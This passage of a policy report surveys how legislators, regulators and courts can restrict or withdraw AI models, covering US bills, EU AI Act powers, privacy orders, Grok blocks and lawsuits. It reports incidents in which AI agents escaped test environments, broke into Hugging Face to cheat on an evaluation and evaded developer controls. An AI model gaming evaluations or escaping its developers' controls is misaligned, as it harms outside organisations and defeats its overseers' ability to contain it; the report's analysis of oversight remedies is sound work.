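The break-in at Hugging Face is a closer case. OpenAI's models attacked another company to cheat on an evaluation, a goal nobody had given them. That meets the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario unless the exclusion for testing applies. OpenAI could argue that everything happened during a structured test of hacking ability. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The department's reading is more sensible, since the exclusion exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI would have a serious argument.

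The published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain the poor fit. The sponsors could fix it by excluding only tests that stay inside their controlled environment. To cover a case like the jailbreak, they would have to let officials act on a credible risk, which would make the power much broader and easier to abuse.

### Bills that would let Commerce block a model

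The other main proposals would let the government act on expected danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, three of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Government delay would then keep a new model off the market, whereas in June it left Fable 5 on sale until the government acted.

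Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate models. Trahan wrote the original version, from July, with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill. The original version would have had a federal official license these organisations and would have fined developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

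The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developer uses them internally and before it releases them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the developer's research. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

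Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, the jailbreak fell far short of that standard, so the company is proposing a rule that would have protected it. The draft would also override some state AI laws. One advantage of the standard is that everyone would know in advance what officials must show, which they never had to do publicly in June.

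| Proposal | Who could block a model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Introduced in the House in July |
| Anthropic's draft | The federal government | Imminent risk of very large harm | Confidential draft, pitched to lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in Commerce | If it judges the model dangerous | Put forward by Trahan, not law |
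| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | If a release seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Before every release of an advanced model, unless it approves | Introduced by Schiff, not law |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three Commerce bills with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. She released an outline with Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer on 19 November. In September, Republican senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill-switch bill, but senators expected no progress on it or on rival proposals, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

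Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats wrote most of these proposals and will control the next Congress, which should help. But President Trump could veto any of the bills, and he already gets much of what the MONITOR Act would provide by asking for it, without published standards or court review.

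## Which regulators outside the United States can order a model off the market?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order an AI model off the market. It gained this power on 2 August 2026 and had not used it by early December. The US Congress is still debating a similar law. Other regulators have acted under older laws. Italy and South Korea used privacy law against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexual images. China checks chatbots before the public can use them.

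### From an alert to a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The most capable are classed as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

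The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. A case that went all the way would run roughly as follows.

1. A panel of independent experts alerts the AI Office. Article 90 of the Act allows this if the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel. At least a simple majority must support an alert, according to Springlex (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules.
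2. The Commission asks the developer for documents. Under Article 91, it must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
3. The AI Office evaluates the model, either because the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). The procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, let the Commission demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.
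4. The AI Office holds a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the model's risks and safeguards. This is optional, and can also take place before a request for documents or access.
5. The developer offers commitments. If it promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
6. The Commission requests measures. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

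The Commission can skip some of these steps. For example, it can ask for documents without an alert. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the commitments to those in EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a finding that it broke the law.

### How little the Act requires for a withdrawal

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, not for the models inside them. A withdrawal is any measure meant to prevent a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". A recall applies to systems that organisations already use, and means returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them.

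This distinction suits physical goods, since a shop can stop selling a toaster without collecting the ones it has sold. It makes little difference for a hosted model, because the developer supplies the model afresh with every answer, so stopping the supply also stops the use. It matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because a withdrawal could force the developer to close its download page, but a recall would require it to disable copies it doesn't control.

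Under Article 93, the only test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is the one that applies to every measure, that it must be "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must also have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set that condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, although these are the harshest measures.

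On a literal reading, the Commission could request a model's withdrawal without having evaluated it, but officials will probably be more cautious than that. Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate, with restriction or withdrawal as the most extreme step. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, spoke of restricting a model's availability only "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe.

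The procedural rules add a faster route with a clearer test. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach. Articles 90 to 94 of the Act don't mention interim orders, so a developer that received one could question whether a procedural regulation can create this power.

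### The developer's rights and the fines

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. An ordinary request would therefore take at least two weeks, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the American order in June.

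The Commission "requests" a withdrawal, but it can fine a developer that refuses. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or denies access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to Recital 169, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act.

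### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with the companies on 31 July, two days before the new powers began. Both companies provided documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

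The next stage would be formal proceedings, which could end in fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had asked them, among other things, whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU.

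Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that it is legally unsettled whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the tests.

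The Commission maintains that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes this statement and several experts who disagree about it. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale. He thinks applying it to an unreleased model raises complex questions of interpretation.

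The exemption fits Anthropic's internal research model best, because customers had never had access to it. It is a weaker defence for any model already on sale in the EU at the time of the test. The Act excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, but this probably doesn't help the Commission. Article 3 defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack real companies.

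The Commission seems to think the Act covers some incidents in testing. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, a withdrawal would be a poor remedy, because European customers would lose the models while the company could continue the tests that caused the damage. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also claim to have shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problems. This would address the tests directly, and Anthropic has already imposed such a limit on its internal evaluations.

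The AI Office may also be short of staff. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, after the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in August 2023, it opened its first case within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

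### Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets national authorities order a company to stop using people's personal data. Such an order can shut down a whole chatbot service, because a chatbot can't answer its users without processing what they type.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an urgent order taking ChatGPT off the market in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and had not told people it was doing so. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check to keep out children under 13. On 20 March, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

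In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, none of which required a new model. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and let people object to its use for training, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to offer a way to correct or delete false information, rely on a valid legal basis and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

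The investigation continued long after the service returned. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. By then the original order had long since achieved its purpose, and the appeal couldn't undo the four weeks the service had spent offline.

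The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found the answer completely inadequate and on 30 January prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data.

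The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but many people who had installed it could still use it. The order had no end date and no list of conditions like the one for ChatGPT. To return properly, DeepSeek would first have had to accept that the GDPR applied to it. OpenAI had cooperated within days, which probably explains much of the difference in outcomes.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took the milder step of recommending that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek admitted that it had partly neglected the country's privacy law and suspended downloads from 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

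In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and the regulator told it to delete the prompts it had already transferred. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. The suspension lasted longer than ChatGPT's in Italy, but far fewer people lost a service they were using.

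### The blocks on Grok

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly, including some of children.

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia blocked Grok the next day. Its regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and complained that their responses relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines also briefly blocked Grok that month.

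Other authorities investigated but left Grok available. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which lets it ask a court to block a service. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because its powers under the AI Act didn't begin until August.

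xAI first restricted the image tool in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Critics replied that this turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained some sexualised pictures.

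Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days, once it was satisfied with X's new safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February and warned that it would block Grok again if the problem returned. The blocks probably contributed to the stricter rules of 14 January, but so many governments were putting pressure on xAI at once that the rules can't be attributed to any single measure.

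### Registration before release in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can block a chatbot before its public release. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers the major public chatbots.

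The company applies to the CAC's provincial office with information about its model, training data and safeguards. The office reviews the application and can test the model before passing the file to the national regulator. A 2024 technical standard indicates what the company has to show. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The tests cover crime, discrimination and political content, so a model can fail for being too frank about the government.

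By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. An app that only calls a registered model from another company can use a simpler local procedure.

The CAC can still act against a service after registration. If a service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. The CAC can order the company to fix a breach by a deadline, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked inside China. In June 2025 the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and AI agents, in the first stage of a campaign against misuse.

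These rules concern services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A test like OpenAI's or Anthropic's would therefore raise much the same problem as in Europe.

### Model, app or country

| Measure | What it targets | Where it applies | What can stay available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 93 | The model | The EU market | The model outside the EU, and downloaded copies |
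| Italy's order on ChatGPT | OpenAI's use of personal data | People in Italy | Other products built on OpenAI's models |
| Italy's order on DeepSeek | DeepSeek's use of personal data | People in Italy | DeepSeek's published weights |
| South Korea's suspension | New downloads of the app | South Korea | Installed apps, the website and the weights |
| Blocks on Grok | Access to the chatbot | Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok in other countries |
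| China's suspension power | A service for the public | Mainland China | Internal use, and services offered only abroad |

Only the European Commission's power covers the model itself. If the Commission had a model withdrawn, every app built on it would have to stop using it in the EU. Italy's order on ChatGPT was much narrower, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, remained available to Italians throughout.

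None of these powers gives a regulator control of a model worldwide. A developer could comply with a European request by blocking European users, as OpenAI did in Italy, and keep serving everyone else. Anthropic couldn't do that in June because the American order depended on users' nationality, which is harder to check than their location.

Whether a narrow order is enough depends on the regulator's reason for issuing it. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so a company in Italy or South Korea could legally run it on its own servers without sending anything to China. This didn't undermine the privacy orders, because the regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled people's data. If they had feared that R1 would help someone design a weapon, removing the app would have done almost nothing to prevent that.

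## Can a court order a model withdrawn or destroyed?

A court can order a company to stop offering a model or even to destroy it, but only after someone sues. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have removed a leading language model this way. Most plaintiffs have asked for money or product changes, and in June Legion LegalTech sued to have a model brought back.

### What a judge can order

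An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that ignores one can be fined for contempt. An injunction can be very narrow. In April 2026, for example, a woman asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI keep one user off ChatGPT. An injunction can also forbid a model from giving certain answers, bar a group such as children from using it, or ban it altogether. Destroying a model is harsher than banning it, because the company can't restore the model if it wins on appeal.

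In the United States, a plaintiff who can't wait for a trial can ask for a temporary injunction. The judge generally considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether money could repair the harm later, whom the order would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. The last two are particularly difficult for a plaintiff who wants a popular model taken offline, because millions of people outside the lawsuit would lose access to it.

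### Deleting algorithms built on unlawful data

The clearest cases of forced destruction come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Under a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, a company that obtains data illegally has to give up the data and whatever it built with them.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Legal theory | What the company had to delete |
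|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Deception | Those photos, face data collected without consent, and models built with users' photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' consent | Children's privacy law | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
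| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in the chain's shops wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves | Unfair practice | Customers' images and any algorithms developed with them |

All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that contested it. The models were also fairly easy to replace. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a face-recognition model built without the disputed photos.

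The FTC doesn't appear to have used the remedy on a large language model since. The WW order covered models built even partly on the children's data. Developers train large language models on much of the public internet, so an order with the same wording could require them to destroy a whole model because of a tiny share of its training data.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict generative AI at all. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. It cancelled that order in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

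### Destruction under copyright law

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a judge order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. The order can also cover equipment for making them, such as printing plates and film negatives. For a language model, the question is whether the weights are a copy of the books and articles the model was trained on, or something like a printing plate. If training on the works was fair use, the plaintiff would need some other infringement to justify destroying the model. Even if the plaintiff wins, the judge may choose a milder remedy.

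The best-known request came in December 2023, when The New York Times asked a federal court to order all GPT models and training sets that contain its work destroyed. The case was still pending in November 2026.

Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy pirated files, but not to destroy or retrain any version of Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. His ruling on training left the authors little basis for demanding that Claude be destroyed or retrained. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with any copies made from those files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

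### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court came closer to treating a model as an infringing copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both storing them in the weights and including them in answers counted as reproduction under copyright law.

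The court prohibited both kinds of reproduction and awarded GEMA damages, but it did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. Obeying the prohibition literally would still be difficult, because a filter could stop ChatGPT from outputting the lyrics but would leave them in the weights. To comply fully, OpenAI would have to remove them from the model or stop running it where the ruling applies. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

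A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite view in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, holding that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy" because they did not store the pictures. The two courts applied different laws to different models, and nobody had shown that Stability's model contained the pictures in the way OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. But a request to destroy a model under copyright law is much stronger if a court accepts the Munich court's reasoning.

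### What the states want from OpenAI

American states have sued OpenAI mainly under consumer protection law. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, was the first to sue, on 1 June 2026. In his complaint, he asks for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and on collecting young children's data without parental consent. He doesn't expressly ask there for ChatGPT to be withdrawn.

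The state argues in one passage of its complaint that the dangers of ChatGPT outweigh any benefit of having such a chatbot available. But in another, it argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design "while still producing a generative AI chatbot", which suggests repairing ChatGPT rather than withdrawing it. The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data to improve ChatGPT. This resembles the case against WW, but the state doesn't ask for the resulting models to be deleted.

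On 28 September, Florida filed a motion for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language. It argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

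Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa added a claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI removes safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Abatement" means ending a public nuisance, a condition that harms the community. The alleged nuisance is the way OpenAI tests its models, so taking ChatGPT away from customers wouldn't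 end it.

| Plaintiff | What it wants the court to order | Effect on models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Destruction of GPT models containing its work | The models would be gone for everyone |
| Florida | No new models without independent guardrails, no minors on ChatGPT | Adults would keep ChatGPT |
| Eight other states | Changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections, plus penalties and damages | ChatGPT would stay, in altered form |
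| California | An end to the alleged nuisance, an injunction and penalties | Probably small, since the dispute is about testing |
| Four non-profits | A halt to new models at five companies | Probably small, unless the order also covers existing models |

Some of the eight states' demands would also restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No accepted test can show alignment today, so such an order could last indefinitely.

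### The suit to stop new models

The broadest request comes from four non-profits, which sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence among five practices the groups call unlawful.

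Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own statements. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

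These statements embarrass the companies, but they are general forecasts, and a judge will want to know which practice breaks which law. California's Unfair Competition Law largely relies on prohibitions in other laws, and the state's main AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't forbid building superintelligence. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. An advocacy group can sometimes meet that condition by showing that it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the problem. The states don't have to show such a loss, which makes their suits the more serious threat even though they ask for less.

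### Is a ban on a model a ban on speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone can hear it. A licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act could be challenged as a prior restraint, because nobody could read a new model's answers until an official had approved the model. An injunction against a whole model could be challenged on the same ground.

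The closest precedent is a dispute over encryption software. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export it, and counted posting it online as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 three appeals judges ruled, 2 to 1, that source code was speech and the licensing rule an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court made a new decision. The judges had stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads model weights that way, so the argument for protecting models as speech has to rest mainly on the answers they produce.

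Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold that they did, in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. EFF and CDT (2025), two digital rights groups, urged the court to consider the rights of users, who have an interest in receiving information whether or not a machine can "speak". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could decide. The issue has come up again in a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

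The free-speech objection is weakest when a model acts. Breaking into a database doesn't express an opinion, so a court could forbid an agent to do it without restricting any idea. Even licensing speech in advance can be constitutional. In 1965 the Supreme Court indicated that a state could require approval for films if the censor had to prove its case and a court would rule promptly. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for its court review.

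The objection is much stronger against removing a general-purpose model, because removal would also block millions of lawful answers. A judge who takes the objection seriously will prefer a narrow order, such as a filter or an age limit.

### Why judgments come too late

Florida and OpenAI spent the first three and a half months of their case disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI wanted a federal court, and Florida called its arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in the meantime. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on Florida's request for a temporary injunction.

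By the time a court rules, the model in dispute may no longer be the one people use. In its complaint, Florida accuses Altman of releasing GPT-4o without enough safety review, but OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT in February, months before the state sued. A plaintiff can avoid this problem by seeking an order that covers the product or future development, as Florida did. But an order about models that don't exist yet is harder to define and enforce.

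An injunction is also less likely if a publisher already sells licences to AI companies. US judges usually grant one only if damages wouldn't be enough, and the licence fees suggest that they would be. Few people would accept that money could make up for a child's suicide or a cyberattack, so this argument protects AI companies better against copyright claims than against lawsuits by the states.

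### Change without an order

A lawsuit can lead a company to change a product long before judgment. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat while it was being sued, without a court order. In August 2026 OpenAI, already facing Florida's suit and many private ones, introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes the states' strategy as the one that recently won $942 million from Meta in litigation that began in 2023.

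OpenAI did part of what Florida would later request. In August, while several states were investigating the Hugging Face attack, it said it would slow the development of its models (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). By the time Florida filed its motion, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

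Legal pressure probably contributed to these decisions, but OpenAI had also just discovered that its agents could escape from its tests, which was reason enough to slow down. Its pause is easier to end than an injunction would be, because OpenAI can resume training when it considers its safeguards good enough, without having to persuade a judge.

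## What does a withdrawal cost, and when does it fail?

Taking a popular model offline also takes it away from people who were using it harmlessly. The June 2026 suspension is the best available evidence of the harm this does, but hardly anyone measured the damage. It probably also understates the harm, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, Anthropic's older models kept running, and both suspended models were back within three weeks. Removing a model that businesses had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

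### Who lost what in June 2026

Customers whose software sent requests to Fable 5 were affected first. Their requests began to fail, and they had to switch their code to another model and check that its answers were usable. Some would first have had to find every place they used Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that companies may build such models into internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that send requests automatically. Legion LegalTech, which sued the government, said it had built its platform on Fable 5, but few others can have become so dependent on it in three days.

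Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure seems to cover everyone who could have used Fable 5. The number of people who had come to rely on it would better measure the damage, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that number.

Network defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and any flaws they would have found with it in that time stayed open longer. Nobody appears to have counted those flaws. If GPT-5.5 could find the flaws in Amazon's report, as Anthropic argued, defenders could use it too, so the loss was probably modest for simple flaws. It was serious for flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, which were also the ones the government had most reason to worry about.

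Anthropic's foreign employees were locked out of their company's best models for the same two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the companies' engineers. Their conclusion is probably overstated, because the order didn't apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

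Anthropic later warned investors that the government could take similar action again, which could seriously harm the company's reputation whatever the outcome. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, includes no figure for sales lost in June.

Later results allow a rough upper limit on what the suspension cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. At that rate, all of Anthropic's products brought in about $2.3 billion in 18 days. Most of them stayed on sale, so the suspension probably cost a small part of that sum. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'.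 He doesn't list the suspension among his reasons, so the slowdown may not mean that customers had lost trust.

Investors also seem to have reacted mildly. FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* describes a fall in the price of a contract that tracks the value of Anthropic's shares. According to Mowshowitz, the company's value fell by about as much in prediction markets after its third-quarter results. Only about $8.6 million was staked on the share-tracking contract, so its price is weak evidence of how investors reacted.

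There is no good measure of how many customers switched to other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But their article appeared on 1 July, so most of that rise probably came before the suspension. Someone would have to compare the shares just before and just after 12 June to isolate the suspension's effect.

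### Why the cost makes people hesitate

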